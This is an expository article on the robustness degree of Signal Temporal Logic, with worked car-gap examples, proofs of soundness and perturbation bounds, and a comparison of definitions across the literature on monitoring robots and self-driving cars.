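# The Robustness Degree of Signal Temporal Logic and Its Use in Monitoring Robots and Self-Driving Cars

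## Signals, timed requirements and yes/no monitoring

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Engineers can use it to state requirements that a computer can check, such as that a car gets back to a safe distance within two seconds, that a robot never leaves the range of its wifi router, or that a voltage settles soon after a switch closes. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced STL in 2004 with electronic circuits in mind, and it has since spread to robotics, control engineering and biology. The plain version of the logic checks a recording against a formula and returns yes or no. The robustness degree replaces that answer with a real number whose sign still shows whether the recording meets the requirement and whose size shows by what margin. It is calculated in almost the same steps as the yes/no answer.

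### Signals and predicates

A signal, or trace, is a function w from time to real values. It can carry one quantity or several, such as a car's speed and its distance to the car ahead. In practice, a signal is a finite list of time-stamped samples. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that builds monitors from STL formulas and takes its input in this form, as a sequence of (time, value) pairs.

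Suppose a car records its gap to the car ahead once a second from t = 0 to t = 6 s, and the measurements are 20, 14, 9, 12, 16, 18 and 17 metres. Under a discrete-time interpretation, only these seven instants count. Under a dense-time interpretation, the times between them also count, so the software has to fill in the missing values. All the evaluations below use only the sample times.

The smallest formula is a predicate, a condition f(x) ≥ 0 on the values at one instant. For example, "gap ≥ 15" is a predicate with f = gap − 15, and "gap below 10" is the negation of gap − 10 ≥ 0. The function f can combine several quantities. With speed in metres per second, gap − 2 · speed ≥ 0 holds when the car is at least two seconds' travel behind the one ahead. The number f(x) is called the predicate value, and the yes/no version of the logic uses only its sign.

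A predicate cannot compare a signal's values at two different times. For example, "the gap has shrunk by 5 m in the last second" is not a predicate on the gap, because it depends on both the gap now and the gap a second ago. Donzé and Maler, in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, call this a drawback of the language and mention that their implementation avoids it with an operator that shifts a signal in time. An engineer can also record the closing speed as another signal.

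### The operators

Larger formulas combine predicates using logical operators (not, and, or, implies) and temporal operators (always, eventually, until). Each temporal operator has a time interval, given here in seconds and measured from the current instant, not from the start of the recording. The table gives the Boolean semantics of STL, which define exactly when a signal w satisfies a formula at time t.

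| Formula | w satisfies it at time t when |
|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f, applied to the values of w at t, gives zero or more |
| ¬φ (not) | w does not satisfy φ at t |
| φ ∧ ψ (and) | w satisfies both φ and ψ at t |
| φ ∨ ψ (or) | w satisfies at least one of φ and ψ at t |
| φ → ψ (implies) | w does not satisfy φ at t, or it satisfies ψ at t |
| ♦[a,b] φ (eventually) | w satisfies φ at some instant from t + a to t + b |
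| □[a,b] φ (always) | w satisfies φ at every instant from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ (until) | w satisfies ψ at some instant t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ at every instant from t up to but not including t′ |

When someone speaks of a signal satisfying a formula without naming a time, the time is t = 0.

*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) starts from predicates, "true", not, and, and until, and defines the other operators as shorthand. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". The implication φ → ψ abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ, so it holds whenever φ is false.

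People misread "until" more often than any other operator. The car's recording satisfies (gap ≥ 10) U[0,3] (gap ≥ 15) at t = 3, when the gap is 12 m and grows to 16 m a second later. The recording does not satisfy the formula at t = 1. The gap reaches 15 m within three seconds, at t = 4, so the corresponding "eventually" formula holds, but the gap first falls to 9 m, below the required 10 m.

Published definitions of "until" also differ on whether φ must hold at the instant t′ itself. Donzé and colleagues require it, but Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, do not, as in the table. The difference can matter on sampled data. "The speed is zero until the speed is above zero" sensibly describes a car pulling away under the table's definition, but it is a contradiction if φ must also hold at t′, because the speed would have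 to be both zero and above zero at that instant.

Each interval is measured from the instant at which its operator is evaluated, so the time bounds of nested operators add up. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, gives the example of a signal x that must settle after a trigger. Within 600 time units of the trigger, |x| must drop below 1 and then stay there for at least 300. The requirement is an implication whose right side is ♦[0,600] □[0,300] (|x| < 1). The 300 units can start as late as 600 units after the trigger, so the check may need up to 900 units of signal after the trigger.

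These operators are older than STL. *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) brought temporal reasoning into the verification of computer programs. That work led to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events in a sequence without measuring the time between them. *The Benefits of Relaxing Punctuality* (Alur, Feder and Henzinger) introduced metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which uses continuous time and puts time intervals of non-zero length on the operators. STL is MITL with numerical predicates in place of true-or-false variables.

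### Checking one behaviour, or all of them

Verification means proving that every behaviour a system can produce satisfies a formula, while monitoring means checking a single behaviour against it. Maler, in *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification*, states the difference in terms of sets. Verification is a question of inclusion, whether the set of all the system's behaviours lies inside the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula, and monitoring is a question of whether one behaviour is a member of that second set.

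Checking whether a single run satisfies a requirement (the membership problem) is far easier than verifying that every possible run does. Verification needs a mathematical model of the system, and Tumova and colleagues note that for STL it is in general undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Monitoring does not need a model, so it can be applied to the output of a simulator, a log from a real car, or a black box whose maker will not disclose how it works. The system's complexity affects how long a simulation takes and how many runs an engineer needs, but it does not make checking a single run harder in principle.

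Monitoring checks only the runs it is given. Maler and Ničković note that it can catch faults but cannot guarantee full correctness. A car that meets its requirements on a hundred drives may still violate them on the next. There may also be few runs to check, since simulating a few nanoseconds of a complex circuit's behaviour can take hours or days.

Full proof is mostly infeasible for robots and cars. According to Maler, it would require a very faithful model, requirements that accurately separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and a system small enough for the computation to finish. Some hardware and software components meet these conditions, but a car on a road does not, because models of tyres, weather and other drivers are only useful approximations. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, calls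 complete verification of such systems "impossible, if not meaningless". Engineers simulate and test instead. The logic gives them a precise pass criterion, so they don't have to inspect plots by eye or write a new checking script for each property.

### The car-gap requirement by hand

Suppose the rule for the car is that whenever the gap drops below 10 m, it is back to at least 15 m within two seconds. For a check over the first four seconds of the recording, the formula is

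φ = □[0,4]( (gap below 10) → ♦[0,2](gap ≥ 15) ).

The subformula ♦[0,2](gap ≥ 15) holds at an instant if the gap is 15 m or more at some point in the next two seconds, including that instant. The implication requires this whenever the gap is below 10 m, and the "always" applies the implication at each instant from 0 to 4 s. Requirements that a response follow a trigger by a deadline are very common. Yamaguchi and colleagues use one as their running example, in which a grant must follow each request within five time units.

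A monitor evaluates the formula from the bottom up. It finds the truth value of each predicate at each sample, then of each larger subformula, and finally of the whole formula.

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap (m) | 20 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| gap below 10 | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| gap ≥ 15 | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
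| ♦[0,2](gap ≥ 15) | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| the implication | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

The last two rows stop at 4 s because the "always" covers times only up to 4 s. The samples at 5 and 6 s are still needed because the two-second window that starts at 4 s ends at 6 s.

A response is due only at t = 2, where the gap is 9 m. The samples in that window are 9, 12 and 16, and the 16 arrives at t = 4, the last instant allowed, so the implication holds. At t = 1 the window contains 14, 9 and 12, none of which reaches 15, but the implication still holds because 14 m is not below 10 m and no response is due. Every entry in the bottom row is "yes", so the recording satisfies φ.

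If the recording had stopped at 3 s, the window opening at t = 2 would have contained only 9 and 12. Under the convention that Bartocci and colleagues adopt for finite recordings, an "eventually" fails if its event has not happened by the end, so φ would have been false even though the car was about to recover. A drive in which the gap never drops below 10 m satisfies φ without testing whether the car can recover. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

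### What a yes or no leaves out

LTL has discrete time steps, true-or-false variables and a yes/no verdict. STL uses real time and real-valued variables instead, but at first it kept the yes/no verdict. Donzé and Maler argue that this verdict fits badly with real time and real values. For the requirement x ≤ c, the verdict is "violated" whether x is just above c or far above it, and "satisfied" whether x is just below c or far below it.

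If the gap at t = 4 in the car's recording were 14.9 m instead of 16 m, the window that opens at t = 2 would contain gaps of 9, 12 and 14.9 m, and φ would be false because the largest gap is ten centimetres too short. φ would also be false if the gap shrank to 1 m at t = 3 and stayed there, but a yes/no answer doesn't distinguish this worse drive from the first. Similarly, a response that comes just after its deadline, one that comes much later and one that never comes are all reported simply as violations.

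This matters more because the numbers are inexact. As Donzé and Maler point out, sensors are noisy, simulators make numerical errors, and the constants in a model or formula are often estimates. In the original recording, the gap exceeds the 15 m threshold by one metre at the only instant that determines the verdict. If the sensor was reading 1.5 m too high at that moment, the true gap was 14.5 m and the "yes" is wrong. Had the car recovered to 25 m, the same error would have changed nothing. The verdict is "yes" in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it which one is vulnerable to sensor error.

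Maler raises a further problem with monitoring a running system. If x has to stay below c, a useful monitor warns when x gets close to c, while there is still time to steer it back. A monitor that checks only whether x is below c doesn't change its answer until x has reached c. An engineer can add formulas with tighter limits, but a measure of the remaining distance gives this warning directly.

Margins also matter when judging a set of test runs, because monitoring never covers every behaviour. Donzé and colleagues observe that confidence in such testing can rise when all the sampled behaviours satisfy the requirement robustly. A yes/no monitor gives the same result, a hundred passes, for a hundred simulated drives that each recover to 15.1 m and for a hundred that each recover to 25 m.

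## How a formula is turned into a number

ρ(φ, w, t) is the robustness degree of a formula φ on a signal w at time t. A monitor computes it from the smallest subformulas up, as it does the yes/no verdict, but combines numbers instead of truth values. For "gap ≥ 15" and a gap of 16 m, a yes/no monitor keeps only the sign of 16 − 15 and passes "yes" upwards, while a robustness monitor passes up the number 1.

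### The rules

| Formula | ρ at time t |
|---|---|
| true | +∞ |
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f, applied to the values of w at t |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, w, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, w, t) and ρ(ψ, w, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, w, t) and ρ(ψ, w, t) |
| φ → ψ | the larger of −ρ(φ, w, t) and ρ(ψ, w, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | the infimum of ρ(φ, w, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ♦[a,b] φ | the supremum of ρ(φ, w, t′) over t′ from t + a to t + b |
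| φ U[a,b] ψ | the supremum, over t′ from t + a to t + b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, w, t′) and the infimum of ρ(φ, w, t″) over t ≤ t″ < t′ |

The robustness degree of a predicate f ≥ 0 is the value of f, in f's unit. Negation flips the sign, because a signal that meets a requirement with 3 m to spare misses the opposite requirement by 3 m. For example, "gap below 10" is the negation of gap − 10 ≥ 0, so its robustness degree is 10 − gap.

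The margin of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' margins, because the formula fails if either part fails. The margin of an "or" is the maximum, because only one part needs to hold. "Always" is an "and" over every instant in its time window, so its margin is the lowest value in the window. "Eventually" is an "or" over those instants, so its margin is the highest value.

The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, and the supremum is its least upper bound. For a finite list of samples, they are the minimum and the maximum. In dense time, a signal can approach a value without ever reaching it, so a minimum or maximum may not exist. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give the example x = e^(−t), which falls towards zero forever. The formula "eventually x ≤ 0" is false on this signal. Its predicate value,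 −e^(−t), has no maximum, but its supremum is 0, so ρ = 0.

The clause for "until" is easiest to read from the inside. Pick a candidate instant t′ for the switch from φ to ψ. The candidate is worth the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the worst ρ(φ) on the way there, because it needs both. Any candidate in the window will do, so the supremum takes the best one. Here is the calculation for (gap ≥ 10) U[0,3] (gap ≥ 15) on the car's recording at t = 3:

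| Switching instant t′ (s) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap − 15 at t′ | −3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| smallest gap − 10 before t′ | +∞ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| the smaller of the two | −3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The result is 2 m, determined by the 12 m gap at t = 3. A yes/no monitor can stop at t′ = 4, where it finds the first success. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Fainekos and Pappas, points out that a robustness monitor has to continue because a later state may satisfy the formula by a wider margin. At t = 1, where the same formula is false, the result is −1 m.

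The +∞ under t′ = 3 appears because no instant precedes the switch, and the infimum of an empty set is +∞. Empty windows also occur at the end of a recording. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (Koll, Rosulek and Abbas, 2026) gives an example with samples at 0, 5, 7 and 10 and an "until" whose window runs from 4 to 9 time units ahead. At time 7, the window covers 11 to 16 and contains no samples, so ρ is −∞. Donzé and Maler avoid empty windows by holding the signal at its last value forever.

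### The yes/no answer as a special case

Donzé and Maler write "true" as +1 and "false" as −1. The minimum of two such values is +1 exactly when both are +1, the maximum is +1 when at least one is, and the minus sign swaps +1 and −1. The rules in the table therefore give Boolean satisfaction when applied to these values. In the car-gap rule at t = 1, "gap ≥ 10" is +1 and the "eventually" part is −1, so the implication is max(+1, −1) = +1. The implication is also +1 at the other four instants, so the minimum of the five is +1, which matches the "yes" in the Boolean table.

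A program can therefore use the same rules to compute either a true-or-false verdict or the robustness degree ρ, depending on whether it applies them to the signs of the predicate values or to the values themselves. Whenever ρ is not zero, its sign matches the verdict, a property known as soundness. When ρ is zero, the formula can be either satisfied or violated. For example, a gap of exactly 15 m gives ρ = 0 for both "gap ≥ 15" and "gap below 15", but satisfies only the first.

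### The car-gap rule in metres

The requirement is still φ = □[0,4]( (gap below 10) → ♦[0,2](gap ≥ 15) ). The left side of the implication has the value 10 − gap, and the rule for "implies" changes its sign, giving gap − 10. The value of the implication at each instant is therefore the larger of two margins, the current gap minus 10 m and the largest gap in the next two seconds minus 15 m. These margins correspond to the two ways of keeping the rule, never getting too close or recovering in time.

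| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap (m) | 20 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| gap − 10 | 10 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 6 | – | – |
| largest gap in the next 2 s, minus 15 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| the larger of the two | 10 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | – | – |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the bottom row, so ρ = 1 m. That entry is at t = 2, but its value comes from the 16 m gap at t = 4, which is one metre above the threshold. Most of the other samples could change somewhat without affecting ρ. For example, ρ would still be 1 m if the gap at t = 0 were 12 m instead of 20 m.

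Now change the sample at t = 4 from 16 m to 14 m:

| t (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap (m) | 20 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 17 |
| gap − 10 | 10 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 4 | – | – |
| largest gap in the next 2 s, minus 15 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| the larger of the two | 10 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 | – | – |

This time ρ = −1 m, and two samples tie for that value. The dip at t = 2 is a metre below 10 m, and the recovery at t = 4 is a metre short of 15 m. Raising either sample by half a metre raises ρ to −0.5 m, because it brings the drive closer to one way of keeping the rule. Lowering only one of them leaves ρ at −1 m.

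The same calculation separates drives that a yes/no monitor lumps together:

| Gaps from t = 0 to 6 s (m) | Verdict | ρ (m) | Sample that fixes ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 14, 9, 12, 25, 18, 17 | yes | 4 | 14 at t = 1 |
| 20, 14, 9, 12, 16, 18, 17 | yes | 1 | 16 at t = 4 |
| 20, 14, 9, 12, 14.9, 18, 17 | no | −0.1 | 14.9 at t = 4 |
| 20, 14, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | no | −9 | 1 at t = 3 and at t = 4 |

In the top row, the smallest margin comes from t = 1, where the 14 m gap is only 4 m above the trigger and the recovery is still too far off to count. The car later recovers to 25 m, ten metres above the threshold, but this does not raise the minimum. In the bottom row, the car ends up 14 m short of a recovery but only 9 m below the trigger, and the maximum in the implication keeps the smaller shortfall.

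### Variants of "until"

Published definitions differ on whether φ must still hold at the switching instant t′, and this affects the number. For example, the window of (gap below 15) U[0,3] (gap ≥ 15) at t = 2 in the original recording contains gaps of 9, 12, 16 and 18 m. Under the rule in the table above, the best switch is at t′ = 4, where the gap is 1 m above 15. Before that, the gap is at least 3 m below 15, so ρ = 1 m and the formula is satisfied. If φ must also hold at t′, the minimum includes the value of "gap below 15" at t′ = 4, which is −1, so ρ = −1 m and the formula is violated.

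For φ U ψ, Donzé and colleagues require φ to hold at the switching instant t′, as does *Unfolding Continuous Time* (2026), a paper on checking STL formulas over finite signals. Bartocci and colleagues use what logicians call the strict reading, which requires φ to hold only between the current instant t and t′, excluding both. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) also use the strict reading and show how to translate between the versions. An engineer whose software leaves out the switching instant can include it by writing φ U (φ ∧ ψ).

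Donzé and Maler's Boolean definition requires φ to hold at t′, but their definition of ρ uses the other version. Taken literally, the Boolean definition gives "no" for the example above while ρ is +1 m, although the paper states that the sign of ρ matches the verdict. This is probably a slip, and using the same interval in both definitions fixes it. The mismatch doesn't affect "eventually", "always" or the car-gap rule, because their left-hand formula is "true", which holds at every instant.

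### Where the idea came from

George Fainekos and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania introduced the robustness degree in 2006 for metric temporal logic, of which MITL is a restricted form. Their motivating example, which is similar to the car-gap rule, requires a signal that drops below −10 to rise above 10 within two time units. They plot two signals that satisfy this requirement, one of them barely, and show that random noise makes that one violate it.

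The original definition is based on a distance between signals rather than on minima and maxima. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any one time. A formula divides all possible signals into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. The signed distance is how far a signal lies from the boundary between these two sets, positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. In one example, a signal has two samples, 1.7 and then 1.3, and the formula requires the value to stay between 1 and 2 until it falls into the range from 0 to 1. The smallest change that brings the signal to the boundary is lowering the second sample from 1.3 to 1, so the signed distance is −0.3.

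The satisfying set is hard to construct for longer signals. The direct method that Fainekos and Pappas describe goes through every possible sequence of truth values. For the car-gap rule, each sample can be below 10 m, between 10 and 15 m, or at least 15 m. Seven samples give 3⁷ = 2,187 sequences, and a minute of driving at one sample a second gives about 4 × 10²⁸. Fainekos and Pappas therefore defined the recursive value as a computable substitute that is never further from zero than the signed distance. They based its minima and maxima on a quantitative version of linear temporal logic with values from 0 to 1, but allowed the values to be any real number.

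Rizk, Batt and colleagues introduced a different measure for computer models in biology in *On a continuous degree of satisfaction of temporal logic formulae* (2008). They wanted to find reaction rates that make a model of a cell behave as experiments show, and a yes/no verdict doesn't show which failing rates are closer to working. They kept the signal fixed and changed the constants in the formula. In the example from their longer treatment, *Continuous valuations of temporal logic specifications* (2011), the formula requires the concentration of a compound to eventually exceed 20, but in the simulation it peaks at 15. The formula would be true with any constant below 15, so the "violation degree" is the distance from 20 to 15, which is 5.

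Applied to the two thresholds of the car-gap rule, the violation degree is 1 for the recording that recovers only to 14 m, because lowering the 10 m trigger to 9 m or the 15 m target to 14 m would make the rule true. This matches the size of ρ = −1 m, but the two measures differ once a signal satisfies its formula. The violation degree is then zero whatever the margin, so concentrations that peak at 21 and 200 both score zero, while their ρ values are 1 and 180. Losing the margin matters less for the measure's original purpose. Rizk and colleagues used it to guide an evolutionary search over 8 unknown parameters in a yeast cell-cycle model and 30 in a signalling pathway model.

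Donzé and Maler adapted the recursive value to STL in 2010, describing it as a simple reformulation of Fainekos and Pappas's measure. They called it "space robustness" to distinguish it from their "time robustness", which measures how far events can shift in time. They also used ρ to measure how sensitive a result is to a parameter, which a yes/no verdict does not show. On the original car recording, raising the 15 m target by half a metre lowers ρ from 1 m to 0.5 m, while raising the 10 m trigger by the same amount leaves ρ unchanged.

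STL slightly changed the rule for atomic conditions. Fainekos and Pappas use the signed distance from the current value to the set of values that meet the condition, while STL uses f(x) as the engineer wrote it. The two are equal for "gap ≥ 15". For gap − 2 · speed ≥ 0, with a gap of 20 m and a speed of 8 m/s, f(x) is 4, but the straight-line distance to the boundary is 4/√5, about 1.8. Rewriting "gap ≥ 15" as 2 · gap − 30 ≥ 0 doubles f(x) without changing whether the condition is met. A value of ρ is therefore hard to interpret without the predicates used to compute it.

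### Two quantities under one name

Fainekos and Pappas called the signed distance the "robustness degree" and the recursive value the "robustness estimate". Several later papers keep the distinction but rename the recursive value. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) and *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) call it the "robust semantics", and *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) calls it "space robustness".

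In much of the STL literature, "robustness degree" has come to mean the recursive value itself. Donzé and Maler already use it this way in the heading of their algorithms section. Donzé and colleagues present an algorithm for the "robustness degree" but call its output the "robustness estimate". *Unfolding Continuous Time* and *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) use "robustness degree" for the recursive value without comment. Tumova and colleagues call this value "spatial robustness", and Koll and colleagues call it "max/min robustness". Rizk and colleagues use "robustness degree" differently, for how well a model maintains a property under random perturbations.

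The name probably shifted to the recursive value because that is the value people can compute. Readers can tell which quantity a paper means by whether it defines a distance to a set of signals or lists rules with minima and maxima. The two numbers can differ for the same signal and formula, so the definition is worth checking. Below, "robustness degree" means the recursive value ρ, and "signed distance" means the distance to the boundary of the satisfying set.

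## What the sign and the size guarantee

The sign of ρ matches the verdict whenever ρ is not zero, a property called soundness. The verdict also stays the same as long as every predicate value changes by less than |ρ|. Both results hold for every STL formula and have short proofs.

### Why the sign matches the verdict

The proof of soundness is by induction on the structure of the formula. It starts with predicates, then shows for each operator that if soundness holds for the subformulas, it holds for the formula built from them.

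| Formula | If ρ is above 0 | If ρ is below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) ≥ 0 | f(x) is above 0, so the predicate is true | f(x) is below 0, so the predicate is false |
| ¬φ | ρ of φ is below 0, so φ is false and ¬φ is true | ρ of φ is above 0, so φ is true and ¬φ is false |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller value is above 0, so both parts are true | at least one value is below 0, so that part is false |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one value is above 0, so that part is true | the larger value is below 0, so both parts are false |
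| □[a,b] φ | every value in the window is above 0, so φ holds throughout | some value in the window is below 0, so φ fails there |
| ♦[a,b] φ | some value in the window is above 0, so φ holds there | every value in the window is below 0, so φ never holds |

The induction has to prove both halves of the claim together because of the row for negation. Proving that ¬φ is true when its ρ is positive requires the fact that φ is false when its own ρ is negative.

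"Until" combines these cases, since its ρ is a supremum over switching instants t′. If the supremum is above 0, then for some t′, ρ(ψ) is positive at t′ and ρ(φ) is positive at every earlier instant where "until" requires φ, so the formula is true. If the supremum is below 0, then for every candidate t′, either ψ fails at t′ or φ fails at one of those earlier instants, so the formula is false.

Fainekos and Pappas also state the result in reverse. A satisfied formula never has a negative ρ, and a violated formula never has a positive one. Neither version determines whether a formula is satisfied when ρ is zero.

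### When ρ is zero

Donzé and Maler claim that the verdict always equals the sign of ρ, with the sign of 0 taken as +1. The claim fails for ¬(x ≥ 0) when x is 0. The formula is false because x ≥ 0 is true, but its ρ is −0, which is 0, so the rule gives "satisfied". If the sign of 0 is taken as −1 instead, the rule gives the wrong answer for x ≥ 0 when x is 0. Donzé and colleagues corrected this three years later with a theorem that covers only nonzero values of ρ. Koll and colleagues call a value of 0 inconclusive.

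A robustness degree of zero does not determine whether a signal satisfies a formula. As Fainekos and Pappas explain, a point on the boundary of a set is at distance zero from the set whether or not the set includes its boundary. The predicates therefore lose this information, and later minimums and maximums cannot recover it. A monitor that needs a definite answer at zero has to compute the Boolean verdict as well.

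Some papers overlook this. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), which writes its predicates as g(x) > 0, states that a signal satisfies a formula if and only if its robustness is positive. That is correct for the predicates but not for their negations, since when g(x) = 0, the formula ¬(g(x) > 0) is true and its ρ is 0. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) avoids the conflict by defining satisfaction as ρ > 0. Under that definition, a signal at x = 0 satisfies neither x ≥ 0 nor its negation. If satisfaction meant ρ ≥ 0, the signal would satisfy both. The choice matters little to an engineer who requires a positive margin anyway, but "φ or not φ" is no longer a safe step in an argument.

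With noisy measurements, ρ is rarely exactly 0, but some formulas produce this value systematically. Suppose a delivery robot must eventually stop, written ♦[0,10](speed ≤ 0). The predicate value is −speed, which is never positive, so ρ cannot exceed 0. A robot that stops perfectly gets ρ = 0 and fails a test that requires ρ > 0. Writing the condition as speed ≤ 0.1 solves the problem, because a robot at rest then has a margin of 0.1 m/s.

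### How much the signal can change

The guarantee about size compares two signals, w and w′, over the same times. Suppose ρ(φ, w, t) is not zero and δ is smaller than |ρ(φ, w, t)|. If the value of each predicate in φ differs by at most δ between w and w′ at every instant, both signals get the same verdict on φ at t. Donzé and Maler present this as a reformulation of Fainekos and Pappas's results.

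The proof shows by induction on the formula that ρ changes by at most δ. For predicates, this holds by assumption. Negation only flips the sign of ρ, so the size of a change stays the same. For a minimum, suppose each number in a list changes by at most δ. The new minimum is at least the old one minus δ, because no number has fallen by more than δ. It is at most the old one plus δ, because the number that used to be smallest has risen by at most δ. The same reasoning works for maxima, infima and suprema, and "until" is built from these operations. So ρ for w′ is within δ of ρ for w. Since δ is smaller than |ρ|, both values have the same sign, and by soundness both signals get the same verdict. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026), which applies STL to randomly varying signals, writes out this induction operator by operator.

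Nesting doesn't make errors accumulate. A formula with fifty operators moves by no more than its worst predicate does.

For the car, ρ = 1 m means that all seven gap readings could be wrong by up to 99 cm, in any mixture of directions, and the true drive would still keep the rule. An error larger than |ρ| can change the verdict but doesn't have to. If the sensor read 1.5 m too high throughout, the true gaps were 18.5, 12.5, 7.5, 10.5, 14.5, 16.5 and 15.5 m, so the true ρ was −0.5 m and the car broke the rule. If it read 1.5 m too low throughout, the true ρ was 2.5 m and the car kept the rule. The drive that recovered to 25 m has ρ = 4 m, so no pattern of 1.5 m errors can turn its "yes" into a "no".

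In dense time, the guarantee requires a single δ smaller than |ρ| that bounds the change at every instant. It isn't enough for each change to be smaller than |ρ|, because the changes can get arbitrarily close to |ρ|. For example, if x = 1 − e^(−t) and the formula is "eventually x ≥ 0" with no time limit, ρ is 1 because x approaches 1. Lowering x by 1 − e^(−t)/2 changes it by less than 1 at every instant, but the result is −e^(−t)/2, which is always negative. In a finite list of samples, one change is the largest, so it is enough for each change to be smaller than |ρ|.

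An engineer can also read ρ as a margin in the requirement. *Unfolding Continuous Time* notes that tightening every predicate in a formula by ε lowers ρ by exactly ε. Tightening the car-gap rule by half a metre makes it apply when the gap is below 10.5 m and require the gap to recover to 15.5 m. The original drive satisfies this stricter rule with ρ = 0.5 m, and it would satisfy any version tightened by less than a metre.

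### From one run to many

The same theorem can extend the result of one simulation to a whole set of runs. Fainekos and Pappas point out that if the simulated run has ρ above δ, and every run from a nearby starting point or under a bounded disturbance stays within δ of it, then all of those runs satisfy the formula. The bound δ has to come from knowledge of the system.

The size of that bound depends heavily on the system. For example, if a quantity x decays toward zero under a disturbance d according to dx/dt = −x + d, and |d| never exceeds ε, a disturbed run stays within ε of the undisturbed one. If x decays ten times more slowly, so that dx/dt = −0.1x + d, a disturbed run can drift up to 10ε away over time. If the undisturbed run has ρ = 1 for a formula with predicates such as x ≤ 5, the theorem covers disturbances below 1 for the fast system but only below 0.1 for the slow one.

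In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) use the word "resilience" for the largest disturbance under which every run from a given starting state still satisfies the formula. They estimate it by bounding how far disturbed runs can stray. A high ρ on one recording therefore does not show that a vehicle would cope with a stronger gust of wind.

### From predicate values to sensor readings

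The δ in the theorem measures changes in predicate values, not in raw readings. Donzé and Maler state this, calling the predicate values "secondary signals". Donzé and colleagues measure changes in the signal itself, but they allow only predicates of the form x ≥ 0 and leave other functions to a preprocessing step, so their signal and predicate values are the same.

A sensor's data sheet gives the errors in its readings, which an engineer has to convert into an error in the predicate value. For the predicate gap − 2 · speed ≥ 0, suppose the gap reading can be off by 0.5 m and the speed reading by 0.3 m/s. The predicate value can then be off by 0.5 + 2 · 0.3 = 1.1 m, so the verdict is guaranteed to be correct only if |ρ| is above 1.1 m.

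In general, the conversion needs a limit on how fast f changes with its inputs. A function f is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if changing its inputs by some amount never changes f by more than L times that amount. Das and colleagues prove that ρ is Lipschitz continuous when every predicate function in the formula is. According to *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, the constant for ρ can be the largest L among the predicates, because the logical and temporal operators don't increase it. The verdict therefore stays the same under any change in the signal smaller than |ρ|/L. If every reading can be off by the same amount, gap − 2 · speed has L = 3, since an error of 1 in both readings can change the result by 1 + 2.

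Dividing by L also cancels the effect of rescaling a predicate. Writing "gap ≥ 15" as 2 · gap − 30 ≥ 0 doubles both ρ and L, so the tolerated sensor error stays the same.

Some natural predicates have no L. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, and a rule might require it to be at least 2 s. With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s, the time to collision is 2.5 s, and an error of 0.5 m/s in the closing speed changes it to about 2.4 or 2.7 s. At a closing speed of 1 m/s, the time to collision is 20 s, and the same error changes it to about 13 or 40 s. As the closing speed approaches zero, the same error can change the time to collision by an arbitrarily large amount. The predicate gap − 2 · (closing speed) ≥ 0 expresses the same rule whenever the cars are getting closer and has L = 3, so its ρ is much easier to relate to sensor error.

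These guarantees assume a hard limit on the error. For sensors that are usually accurate but occasionally far off, engineers need statistical methods instead.

### Why ρ can understate the margin

The perturbation theorem also relates ρ to the signed distance. If the predicates have L = 1, as "gap ≥ 15" does, and ρ is 1 m, then every signal less than 1 m away gets the same verdict, so the signed distance is at least 1 m. Fainekos and Pappas prove in general that |ρ| never exceeds the absolute value of the signed distance. They define the value of each predicate as a distance, so L cannot exceed 1 for ordinary real-valued signals.

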